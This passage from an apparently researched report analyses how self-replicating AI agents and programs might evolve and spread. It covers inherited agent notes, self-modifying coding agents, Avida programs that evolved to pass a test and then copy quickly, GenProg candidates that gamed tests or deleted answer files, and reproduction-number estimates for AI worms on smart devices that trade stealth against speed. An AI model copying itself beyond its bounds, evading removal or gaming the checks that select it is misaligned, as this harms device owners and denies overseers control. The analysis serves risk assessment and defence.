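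The third method was teaching, which Hintze tested on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an Alibaba model with about 600 million parameters. The offspring started with random weights and learned from the genome and text that its parent generated. After training on two billion tokens, which took about two days on a data-centre GPU, it copied the genome almost perfectly. But it recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on a set of benchmarks.

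Nothing evolved in this test, because Hintze measured only one generation. He expects each further generation to lose more knowledge, and estimates that a consumer graphics card would take about four and a half years to teach 100 offspring on ten billion tokens each. For now, copying a model's weights passes on its abilities far more completely than teaching its offspring does, and takes far less computation.

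### When selection removes variation

The 12 populations that stopped mutating are an extreme case of a general tendency for selection to favour lower mutation rates. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so parents that make fewer errors leave more working offspring. Suppose one offspring in ten has a fatal mutation. A variant that never mutates will leave 11 per cent more working offspring than the others. If it starts as one in a thousand and nothing else differs, it will make up half the population after about 66 generations.

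Selection does not favor a mutating lineage for improvements it might produce later. In living things, according to Hintze, chance and the resources needed for accurate copying keep the mutation rate above zero. A program's mutation rate can fall to zero, and then no later mutation can restore it. If people fix the weakness that such a program uses to spread, none of its descendants will have a different method. Hintze therefore suggests that evolution may limit itself in models that copy their own weights.

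Penalising exact copying did not help either. When Hintze gave a fitness of zero to offspring identical to their parents, all 80 populations he tested died out, either from harmful mutations or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

These models were tiny, and the mutations changed weights regardless of what those weights did. The block-catching lineage avoided the problem by varying the table and leaving most of the copying code alone. More importantly, the argument applies only to random mutation. An agent could copy its weights perfectly and still pass on something it had learned. Hintze describes an untested possibility in which a model copies its weights and then retrains the copy on a collection of texts that the lineage inherits and alters. He calls this "Lamarckian self-modification", after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who believed organisms pass on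 traits they acquire during their lives.

### Deliberate changes

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect changes of this kind to account for much of the speed of AI evolution. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research said in its announcement of their article that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a useful random mutation.

Some earlier evidence suggests that designed changes speed up evolution. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Evolution through Large Models, which used a language model to alter programs that defined robots. The model was trained on records of human programmers' changes and their explanations for them. It explored possible robot designs much faster than random mutation did. But the language model was not a replicator, since it only supplied changes to other programs.

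An AI agent can change itself in several ways, but a change contributes to evolution only if later copies inherit it. That depends on where the agent stores the change and which files it passes on:

| What the agent changes | The next copy inherits the change if | The next copy lacks the change if |
|---|---|---|
| Its working memory | the agent saves what it has learned to a file that it passes on | the copy starts with an empty working memory |
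| Its instructions | the agent passes on the current version | the agent passes on the original prompt |
| Its notes | the notes travel with the other files | the notes stay on the old host |
| Its tools or harness | the agent passes on the altered files | the copy installs the original version again |
| Its weights | the agent sends its own retrained weights file | the copy downloads the published weights |
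| Code taken from elsewhere | the agent saves the code with its own files | the agent only uses the code as an outside service |

In Palisade's chain, an agent had no obvious way to pass on what it had learned during its attack to the next copy. An agent that also saved and transferred a page of notes could have done so. A developer who wants to prevent inheritance can make every copy start from the original files.

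An API-based replicator normally can't retrain the model it rents, but it can easily edit its instructions, notes and tools. If the provider updates the model, every copy that uses it changes at once. This is a change in the replicators' environment, and no copy inherits it from a parent. A weight-based replicator could retrain its own model, but training generally needs more memory and computing power than running the model, and many hosts can barely run it.

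An agent that takes code from elsewhere can also acquire improvements from unrelated lineages or human programmers, much as bacteria pick up genes from one another. Its descendants then inherit those improvements, even though none of their ancestors discovered them.

### Five generations of notes

In October 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents inherited notes left by their predecessors. The agents were instances of Qwen3.5-9B, the small model that Zhou and Freeman had also tested on nine types of hardware. According to the technology site Digital Trends, the agents' success rate rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. The experiment bears on self-improvement, which The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) distinguishes from copying a model to new hardware. Most of the debate about Anthropic's research has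 concerned the replication tests.

If only the notes changed between generations, the improvement required no retraining, so an API-based replicator could achieve it as easily as a weight-based one. The result also shows that a lineage can improve considerably in very few generations. Hintze's population needed 16 generations to become good at copying itself, and at one point it nearly died out.

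A rise in success from one generation to the next does not show that selection caused it. Suppose that every agent has exactly one successor, which reads its notes and adds to them. All agents then have the same fitness. In Cadotte's equation for the make-up of the next generation, the fitness terms cancel, leaving

q′ⱼ = Σᵢ qᵢQᵢⱼ

The population can still change because the offspring of variant i can differ from their parent, as described by Qᵢⱼ. If agents usually improve the notes they receive, better notes become more common through accumulated learning, even though no lineage leaves more descendants than another. Selection would contribute only if agents with better notes had more successors, for example because the researchers passed on only the notes of agents that succeeded.

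Digital Trends describes agents reading their predecessors' notes but mentions no competition between different sets of notes, so accumulated learning is the more likely explanation. Researchers could test this by running the experiment twice, once with notes from agents chosen at random and once with notes from successful agents only. If success rose by the same amount in both, selection would have added nothing. They could also let one agent make five attempts and keep its own notes. If it improved just as much, successive generations would have contributed only a way to preserve the notes.

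Learning and selection can also favour different notes. An agent trying to do its task well might leave a note advising its successors to check every step twice. If checking takes so long that they make fewer copies, selection would work against that advice, however much it improved their work.

Among replicators that spread by themselves, selection would begin without anyone arranging it. An agent that sets up copies on other hosts may leave several successors to read its notes, while one that fails leaves none. If better notes make copying more likely to succeed, they will tend to spread. Anthropic's result makes the inheritance part of this process plausible.

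### When developers choose the parents

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, covers several systems in which agents rewrite themselves. One of them, described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), clearly combines deliberate changes with selection. It consists of AI coding agents that modify their own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the newer system replaces the proof with a practical test.

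The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it selects some as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system adds some of the new agents to the archive, where they can become parents later, and discards the rest. Because the archive holds many different agents, not just the current best, the system can follow several lines of development at once.

Agents in this system vary and inherit their parents' changes, and some leave more descendants than others, so the population meets Lewontin's conditions. But the developers fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents can't alter them. An agent can't gain descendants by copying itself faster or hiding from anyone trying to remove it, unless the developers' rules reward that. The system therefore fits the breeder scenario, even though people don't write the individual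 changes.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose developers chose to guide evolution by measuring how productive an agent's whole lineage is. An agent that performs modestly itself can score well on this measure if its descendants do well.

Two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Agents can therefore change how they generate new variants, but this does not by itself let them decide which variants reproduce. An agent that could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents could favour its own descendants, whether or not they were better at the task.

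## What selection has done to self-copying programs

A population of programs can change a great deal without selection. The agents in Anthropic's notes experiment improved over five generations, perhaps only because each one added to the notes it received. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates selection from everything else that makes one generation differ from the last. Researchers can use it to check claims that software has evolved.

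### The Price equation

The equation works for any measurable trait, such as a program's length or how fast it copies itself. Write z for the value of the trait in one copy and w for the number of descendants that copy leaves in the next generation. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(wΔz) ÷ w̄

where:

- Δz̄ is the change in the average value of the trait from one generation to the next.
- w̄ is the average number of descendants per copy.
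- Cov(w, z) is the covariance between the trait and the number of descendants. It is positive if copies with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency. This term is the effect of selection.
- E(wΔz) is the effect of changes between parent and offspring. Δz is the average value among a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value. Multiply it by the parent's number of descendants, then average over all parents. Copying errors, learning and a programmer's edits all belong here.

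Suppose a population has 100 copies. Ninety leave one descendant each. The other ten carry a change that makes them copy faster, so they leave two each. Let z be 1 for a copy with the change and 0 for a copy without it. The average of z is then the share of the population with the change, which starts at 0.1. The next generation has 110 copies, so w̄, the average number of descendants per copy, is 1.1.

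The covariance is the average of wz minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.2 − 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.09. If every offspring matches its parent, the second term is zero and the faster variant's share rises by 0.09 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.08, which takes it from 10 to 18 per cent of the population in one generation. If both variants keep copying at these rates, the faster one makes up 320 of 410 copies after five generations, or about 78 per cent.

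Now suppose that one in ten of the faster variant's offspring loses the change. E(wΔz) is then −0.02, and the share rises to only 16 per cent. Or suppose that every copy leaves exactly one descendant, and a programmer's update gives the change to nine descendants of the slower copies. The share rises to 19 per cent, slightly more than under selection, but the covariance is zero because all copies leave the same number of descendants. Someone who recorded only the shares could therefore confuse the update with selection.

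A positive covariance in a single generation may also be due to luck, for instance if the ten copies happened to land on well-connected hosts. Selection is the better explanation when many separate copies with the same inherited difference repeatedly leave more descendants.

Schmidgall's competing neural programs nearly meet that standard. The learning rate was 0.001 in his first program and settled at about 0.015 in the faster replicators. The number of hidden neurons, the network's internal units, rose from 16 to an average of 31. Two other settings, which controlled the numbers of random inputs and extra outputs, mutated in the same way but did not increase much. Mutation could raise or lower all three, so mutation alone probably would not have nearly doubled the number of hidden neurons.

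### Parasites in Tierra

Schmidgall's programs could change only a few settings. In Tierra, a system that the biologist Thomas Ray developed around 1990, any of a program's instructions could mutate, including those that copied it.

Ray (1991) explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that he confined his programs to a simulated computer partly for safety. He worried that programs evolving in the code of real machines might become viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate. He also doubted that such code could support much evolution, because almost any mutation breaks it. His language had just 32 instructions, and programs located parts of their code by searching for short marker patterns instead of using exact addresses.

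Ray started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, in a memory with room for 60,000. The ancestor could only copy itself. It found the markers at its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory of that size, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and set the copy running. After the system had executed about 400,000 instructions, about 375 copies filled 80 per cent of the memory. From then on, a routine called the reaper removed programs to make room. It generally removed the oldest first, but it removed programs that made many errors sooner. Copying introduced about one random change for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and random changes also occurred throughout the memory at a lower rate.

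One such change produced a parasite by altering a single bit in the marker for the copying routine, which made it identical to the marker at the end of the program. The program therefore calculated its length as 45 instructions and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it, so the offspring could use the copying routine of a full-length program nearby. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

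The parasites harmed the full-length programs only by competing with them, and could copy themselves faster because they were shorter. This advantage shrank as the parasites became common, because fewer of them had a full-length program within reach. When Ray put this parasite together with the ancestor, the two coexisted indefinitely in a repeating cycle.

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasite. When Ray placed the parasite between two of them, its descendants multiplied a little before dying out. Resistant programs could dominate a run for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. Eventually a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could exploit the resistant programs.

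Ray also found hyper-parasites, which could copy themselves and exploit parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups, and cheats later evolved that exploited the groups.

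*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, reports that Ray had expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened. Instead, complex interactions between programs appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

The programs also became much more efficient. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest replicator to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Others grew far larger, up to more than 23,000 instructions. Whether selection favoured short programs depended on how Ray shared out processor time in Tierra. Short programs had an advantage when every program received the same amount, because they had less to copy, but not when the time was proportional to a program's length.

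Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg argue that parasites appear to be inevitable in evolving populations of replicators. Parasites in Tierra depended on being able to run another program's copying routine. Like API-based replicators, they saved space by relying on something outside themselves and couldn't survive without it.

### A complex function in Avida

Tierra's programs gained descendants only by becoming better at copying, surviving or exploiting one another. Avida, the simulated world in which LaBar and colleagues searched for replicators, can also reward programs for other tasks. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used these rewards in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how evolution could produce a feature that needs many parts working together.

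The researchers rewarded nine logic functions, which take one or two strings of 32 binary digits and produce a new one. A program that performed one of them received more processing time and could copy itself faster. The two simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, and a program has to use it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest program the researchers could write to perform EQU took 19 instructions.

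Each population began with identical programs of 50 instructions that could copy themselves but performed none of the functions. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In those 23, the first program to perform EQU was between 51 and 721 mutational steps from the starting program, where a step is a generation in which an offspring differed from its parent.

In one population that the researchers traced in full, EQU appeared at step 111. Of the 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 had no effect on it and 18 reduced it. Two of the harmful mutations cut fitness by more than half. One of these destroyed a simple function that the program already performed, and the next mutation produced EQU. Only two programs ever had the damaged version, yet their descendants eventually took over the population. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program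 lost EQU, so the mutation had been necessary.

The researchers also disabled that program's 60 instructions one at a time. EQU depended on 35 of them, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. To test whether EQU needed any particular simpler function, they ran another 360 populations, each without the reward for one or two of these functions. EQU still evolved in 124, or 34 per cent, which was not clearly different from the original 46 per cent. No single simpler function was essential, but the researchers found that complex functions evolved by building on simpler ones that selection also favoured.

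Avida falls between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. The researchers decided which functions to reward, but a program could gain descendants only by copying itself. The experiment shows that mutation and selection can produce a working mechanism that nobody designed. It also suggests why this would be harder outside a laboratory, where nobody rewards a worm for partial progress. A complex ability would be likely to evolve there only if enough of the intermediate steps helped the worm spread, or at least did it little harm. Even with generous rewards, 27 of the first 50 populations never evolved EQU.

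### When selection defeats a test

In other research, Charles Ofria, one of the researchers on the EQU study, tried to stop Avida programs from evolving faster replication. He wanted to study how they coped with harmful mutations, and faster copying would have confused the results. According to Lehman and colleagues, he had the system pause after every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

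Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria had given the programs the same inputs in every test. Some variants had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population.

Ofria changed the test inputs to match the random ones in the main environment, which helped but did not solve the problem. Some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had about a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the tasks afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main population and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

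Mutation produced programs that responded to the test inputs in many different ways. The test removed those that copied quickly while being tested, and some of the survivors copied quickly elsewhere. The programs had no plan to deceive anyone. Any test used to decide which programs survive favours variants that pass it, whether or not they have the property it is meant to measure. Ofria's last method worked better because it measured copying where the programs competed.

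This also happens to programs that don't copy themselves. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, breeds candidate programs and favours those that pass more tests. In one trial, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted because nothing in it was out of order. In another, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect mark. More recent systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which language models write the variations, could fail in the same way if their tests have similar gaps.

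Selection can also preserve things that look useless. Researchers who evolved programs in early experiments found that the programs kept growing as they filled up with code that did nothing. Mutations in this code were harmless, so programs with more of it were more likely to have working offspring. The extra code protected programs in the short run, but it slowed further adaptation and used more and more computing power.

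A trait can be hard to remove even when it puts the organisms that carry it at a disadvantage. In a simulation called Aevol, researchers evolved organisms that released a substance that benefited their neighbours, then increased the disadvantage of producing it. Most populations soon lost the genes for it, but some kept them every time the researchers repeated the experiment, because those genes overlapped with others that the organisms needed to live. A mutation that removed the trait usually damaged something essential as well.

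Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 accounts from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such failures occur. Most of the researchers solved the problems once they noticed them. They could stop an experiment, inspect the programs, change the rules and start again.

### Replicators from random code

Ray and Lenski both began with a hand-written program. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues investigated whether replicators would appear without one. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 random strings, each 64 bytes long, and treated them as programs in BFF, a minimal language with ten instructions. In each round, the system joined random pairs of strings, ran each pair as a single program, and then separated the halves. A program could overwrite itself or its partner while it ran. Nothing scored the programs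 or rewarded them for copying.

Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, and about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. Few of these replicators can have been present from the start. When the researchers planted a hand-written replicator, a takeover followed within 128 rounds in 22 per cent of runs, compared with only 3 of 1,000 runs without one. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

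Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, revised that conclusion. Their team included some of the same researchers, who in 2024 had been able to detect replicators only after a takeover. The new study tested individual programs instead. It ran each program repeatedly beside random partners and counted it as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes were reliably preserved. The researchers then compared the soup with simply generating random strings:

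| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---:|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings with the byte frequencies found in the soup | 1.7 million |
| Random strings in which about half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other useful byte value made more common | 94,000 |

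Interaction did better than completely random strings but worse than random strings with a better mix of bytes. It also did worse than starting from existing strings and mutating only one byte in 200 at each step, provided that the best mix was used. That method needed 1.9 million programs.

When the researchers stopped the soup from building longer sequences out of pieces it had already copied, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. Random changes can therefore produce a replicator, but it cannot spread without access to other programs' space.

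How easily replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw one arise in SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write took 60 bytes. They designed a variant in which a replicator needed only 25 bytes, and still none arose. In both versions of SUBLEQ, a hand-written replicator often took over quickly.

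Length is a likely reason, since short replicators are much easier to find by chance. A byte has 256 possible values, so each extra byte that must have one exact value makes a chance match 256 times less likely. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes an earlier example, in which John Koza found self-copying programs in the language Lisp by random search and then evolved them further.

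A worm is far too long to appear this way, and a weight-based replicator is longer still, so someone has to create the first of each. But the soup experiments show that once replicators exist, competition can continue without further design. In a version where Forth programs could interact only with their neighbours on a grid, one replicator soon took over the whole space. After 20,000 steps, several slightly different replicators were competing.

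### Accidental changes in viruses

Viruses and worms have been spreading on real computers for decades, with ample time for copying errors. Even so, Ray wrote in 1991 that these programs could replicate but, fortunately, not evolve. Lenski and colleagues wrote in 2003 that computer viruses needed direct intervention to mutate and evolve. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami wrote in *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011) that, apart from some failed attempts, self-evolving malware "has yet to appear". As far as they knew, people had engineered all of the more than 700,000 new malicious programs produced in 2007 alone.

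One obstacle is that ordinary code breaks easily. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that in languages built for artificial evolution, from several per cent to tens of per cent of mutations leave a working program. In the instruction set of most personal computers, only a fraction of a per cent of a program's code can be changed without breaking it. They consider a population most able to evolve when 10 to 40 per cent of mutations are neutral, since lineages can then accumulate changes without constantly dying out.

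Iliopoulos and colleagues call the automatic disguises of many viruses cryptic variation, because they change how a virus looks but not what it does.

A few accidents produced new variants that could still copy themselves. Damage to a non-essential part of CIH, a Windows virus, created a variant that most scanners missed. A fault in Microsoft Word randomly corrupted macro viruses, which spread as small programs inside documents, and produced thousands of variants. Many of these still worked because the original viruses were written to continue after an error and needed only a single command to copy themselves.

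Viruses have also combined with other malware. A virus called Pinfi infected worm files, and the worms carried it to new machines. Security products did not always detect an infected worm, so the combination helped both survive. Macro viruses that infected the same document sometimes merged their code.

The damaged CIH virus comes closest to natural selection. Nobody wrote the change, the variant's copies inherited it, and it probably helped them survive on machines with scanners. But Iliopoulos and colleagues do not report how many descendants the variant or the original left, so the covariance in Price's equation is unknown. The corrupted macro viruses show plenty of heritable variation, but many of the variants may have spread no better than the originals. Pinfi and the worms it infected formed a useful new combination that no author planned. None of these accounts describes a second improvement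 that built on the first, as dozens did before EQU evolved.

Iliopoulos and colleagues nevertheless thought that malware could evolve complex behaviour if it had a better source of functional variation. They cited an experiment in which *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and argued that malware could go through that many generations in weeks. To do so in three weeks, a worm would need a new generation about every minute. That is plausible for a small program with many vulnerable hosts, but not for current weight-based replicators. At the pace of Palisade's chain, about 54 minutes per hop, 31,500 generations would take more than three years. An agent that improved itself deliberately might need far fewer generations.

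### Changes that people write

Malware has changed enormously even if natural selection has contributed little. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares 25 years of malware history to ecological succession, in which one community of species replaces another. It attributes the changes to outside disturbances, competition between kinds of malware, and an arms race with antivirus software. This reasonably explains why some kinds flourished and others declined. It does not require new kinds to have arisen by mutation, and people could have written them all.

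The Mirai botnet illustrates the difference. According to Engadget, in 2016 its operators attacked Sony's PlayStation Network and disrupted Dyn, which helps computers find websites. Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter became unreachable for many users in the United States and parts of Europe. Mirai's source code became public that year, and other people used it to write many variants.

A family tree of these variants would look much like the result of evolution, with a common ancestor, branches and inherited features. Suppose a programmer adapts one of them to a new type of camera, and it then infects more devices than its rivals. In Price's equation, the programmer's edit belongs in the second term, because it made the new version different from its parent, and the variant's later success belongs in the first. Selection can therefore act on differences between variants even when programmers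 created those differences.

A programmer who starts the next version from the most successful variant is doing a form of selective breeding, with the variants tested in the field. To credit natural selection with a new ability, researchers would need to find heritable changes that nobody wrote and show that these changes repeatedly led to more copies.

AI agents could blur this distinction, since they can write changes themselves. Michael Bailey, the Mirai researcher, told Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to change its behaviour the way some worms do, which Anthropic did not attempt. This requirement seems too strict, because copies can also inherit an agent's edits to its notes, instructions or tools.

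Communication between agents can also resemble evolution. In July 2026 many AI agents shared information during an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shared information can change the behaviour of many agents at once, as a software update does, without any of them making a copy. Even large-scale coordination is therefore not evidence of selection. To establish selection, investigators would have to trace which agents made copies, what those copies inherited, and whether the inherited differences affected how many further copies they made.

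## What makes a population of copies grow or die out

Whether a population lasts depends on its total gains and losses, so it can die out even while selection favours one variant within it. Suppose half the copies of a worm leave 0.8 descendants each on average and the other half leave 0.4. The first variant makes up a larger share of each generation, but each generation is smaller than the last, and eventually neither variant is left.

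### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, to summarise gains and losses. For software, R is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before someone removes it. *Emergence failure of early epidemics* describes the usual picture for a disease, in which the first patient infects R other people on average, each of them infects R more, and cases grow exponentially at first if R is above 1.

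R determines whether a population can grow, but how fast it grows also depends on the time between generations. With an R of 1.5 and two days between generations, a population doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 1.7 generations, or about 3.4 days. With the same R and one hour between generations, it would double in about 1 hour 43 minutes.

A single founder can fail even when R is above 1. Suppose the number of copies that each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when events occur independently at a steady average rate. With an R of 1.5, the founder has a 22 per cent chance of making no copies at all. If it does make some, their lineages may still die out later. Let q be the probability that the founder's whole lineage eventually dies out. If the founder makes k copies, all k of their lineages must die out, which has probability qᵏ. Averaging over the possible values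 of k gives

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

For R = 1.5, the smallest solution is about 0.42, so the lineage dies out about 42 per cent of the time. When R is 1 or less, the only solution is q = 1, so every lineage dies out.

A population is more likely to die out when a few copies do most of the copying. If each copy always has the same chance of being removed before it completes its next copy, the probability q that a single founder's line dies out is 1 ÷ R, which is 67 per cent for an R of 1.5. A worm that disappears after one release may therefore still have an R above 1. Ten founders released together would all fail 1.7 per cent of the time on this assumption, and less than 0.02 per cent of the time with the Poisson distribution.

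### Repeated releases

When R is below 1, a lineage produces an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R) copies before it ends, counting the founder. With an R of 0.9, that is ten copies. Most lineages are much smaller than the average. If the number of copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, more than half of lineages consist of only one or two copies, while a few grow far beyond ten.

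A population can persist with an R below 1 if someone keeps releasing new founders. At an R of 0.9, one release per generation would sustain about ten running copies. Someone who saw only those copies might think the population was sustaining itself. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with diseases that people catch from animals. *Real Time Bayesian Estimation of the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Infectious Diseases* counts infections from animals separately from infections between people, and notes that a pathogen may enter a human population many times before it adapts and causes epidemics.

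Each release also gives a replicator another chance to adapt. Suppose one new copy in 1,000 carries a heritable change that raises R from 0.9 to 1.5. At the original R of 0.9, a lineage makes an average of nine new copies before dying out, and a copy with the change has a 58 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage. Each release therefore has about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a lasting lineage. After 100 releases the chance is about 40 per cent, and after 500 it is more than 90 per cent. Reducing the original R from 0.9 to 0.5 would cut the risk from each release to about a ninth, because the average lineage would make only one new copy.

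Live vaccines show that this can happen. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened virus designed to have an R below 1, but *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* notes that such vaccines can evolve to spread more easily. According to the paper, its results on emergence should also apply to established pathogens whose R has dropped below 1 because of vaccination or drugs.

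A large software population could keep producing variants while it shrinks. If defenders reduce R to 0.9 when 10,000 copies are running, they and their descendants will make about 90,000 more copies before dying out. At an R of 0.5, they will make about 10,000. If every copy is identical, more copies don't give the replicator more chances to adapt. But even an unchanging worm's R can rise above 1 if its surroundings change, for example if a new product with a weakness the worm can exploit becomes popular.

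### What sets R for software

A copy's contribution to R depends on how many hosts it tries to enter, how often it succeeds, and how long it lasts. Attempts succeed less often as the replicator uses up vulnerable hosts. Suppose a worm with an R of 1.5 picks vulnerable hosts at random. Once it occupies a third of them, a third of its attempts reach hosts it already occupies, and R falls to 1.

The worm's survival depends on whether owners fix the weakness it exploits or only clean their devices. If a cleaned device can catch the worm again, the worm can persist on about a third of the vulnerable devices. If owners also fix the weakness, the worm reaches about 58 per cent of the vulnerable devices in total and then dies out. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says that many cheap connected devices can't be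 fixed, and that the only way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one.

The rate of removal matters as much as the supply of hosts. Suppose a copy installs others one at a time, and s is the probability that it lasts long enough to complete an installation. It completes at least one with probability s, at least two with probability s², and so on. Adding these up gives

R = s + s² + s³ + … = s ÷ (1 − s)

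R is above 1 only if s is above one half. If some installations fail for other reasons, R falls in proportion.

The clean-up of the Mirai botnet gives a rough idea of s. According to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, quarantining infected homes cleared 92 per cent of infections in 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when customers were not notified. The table below combines these figures with Anthropic's estimated set-up times on Android TV boxes. The first two times are for Qwen3.5-9B and the last two are for Gemma4-26B-A4B. The table assumes that the daily chance of removal is constant, every installation succeeds, and vulnerable hosts are plentiful.

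| Time to set up a new copy | R with quarantine | R without notifying customers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 28 hours | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| 51 hours | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 71 hours | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 150 hours | 0.5 | 1.2 |

On these figures, quarantine turns growth into decline only at the slowest speed. If half the installations failed, every value of R would halve, and quarantine would also bring R below 1 at 71 hours. A real AI replicator could be easier or harder to find than Mirai.

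The table also treats each copy as a single infection, but a large model split across several devices is much more fragile. If a copy of the Gemma model needed the same 15 boxes throughout, all 15 would have to last until it finished setting up another copy. At the slower removal rate, the chance that all of them last 71 hours is 1.4 per cent. To keep R above 1, the copy would have to hold spare boxes or replace lost ones quickly. A model's memory requirement therefore affects how likely a copy is to survive, as well as how many copies fit on the available devices.

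Self-replication is even harder for very large models. In Live Science, an expert says that anything as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, currently needs too many resources to self-replicate.

Sending a small copy takes little time compared with setting it up. A 13.5-gigabyte model takes 90 minutes to send at 20 megabits per second, while set-up takes 28 hours or more. But the transfer may reveal the copy to defenders. TechRadar reports Anthropic's view that AI worms would have to balance stealth against speed. Sending files more slowly could raise R if it extended a copy's life enough to make up for the lost time.

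Tests that end when a new copy answers a request can't measure R, because they don't show how long the copy would last.

### How quickly AI replicators might multiply

Zhou and Freeman suggest that a replicator on household devices may be slow, with a doubling time of days. They didn't observe a population doubling, but the estimate fits the set-up times of 28 to 150 hours. If every copy installed another in that time and nobody removed any, the population would double every 1.2 to 6.3 days.

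Removal would slow this further. With a 71-hour set-up and Mirai's slower removal rate, about 75 per cent of copies would survive each round and make one more copy each. The population would then grow by half every 71 hours and double in about five days. With quarantine, doubling would take about 13 days.

Even so, slow doubling can produce a large population. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years at 28 hours per device, and argues from this that the threat is not very intimidating. But that figure adds up the working time of every agent, and new copies would work in parallel. A population that starts on one device would pass two million after 21 doublings. That would take about 25 days at 28 hours per doubling, or about five months at a week per doubling. Both estimates assume that the replicator keeps finding vulnerable devices and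 keeps doubling at the same rate.

The delay could be far shorter on better hardware. Palisade's four-country chain took about 54 minutes per hop on data-centre GPUs. If every copy had kept making another at that pace, the population would have doubled every 54 minutes. Such machines are much scarcer and usually better protected than TV boxes, so this pace could not last long. Conventional worms are faster still. A worm that spread from one machine to 30,000 in ten minutes would go through about 15 doublings, or one every 40 seconds.

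Some security experts doubt that AI replicators are a serious threat yet. According to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, they argue that the models are too big to move efficiently and couldn't get enough computing power to run independently. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. The criticism is fair for today's cheap devices, and a population that took days to double would give defenders more time to respond than a fast worm does. But if R stayed above 1, a slow replicator would keep spreading until hosts ran short or defenders removed copies faster. Zhou and Freeman also expect slow replicators to be an early sign of faster ones that can break into better-protected machines.

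### When copies help one another

These calculations assume that a copy is equally capable in a small population and a large one. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) consider what happens if agents become more capable by working together.

The model first covers agents that work alone. Each makes one attempt in a fixed period to add others to the population. An attempt succeeds with probability q and then adds κ agents on average. Over the same period, the population loses a fraction μ of its agents. An agent therefore lasts 1 ÷ μ periods on average, and R, the average number of agents it adds in that time, is κq ÷ μ. R doesn't depend on the size of the population, because doubling the number of agents doubles both gains and losses.

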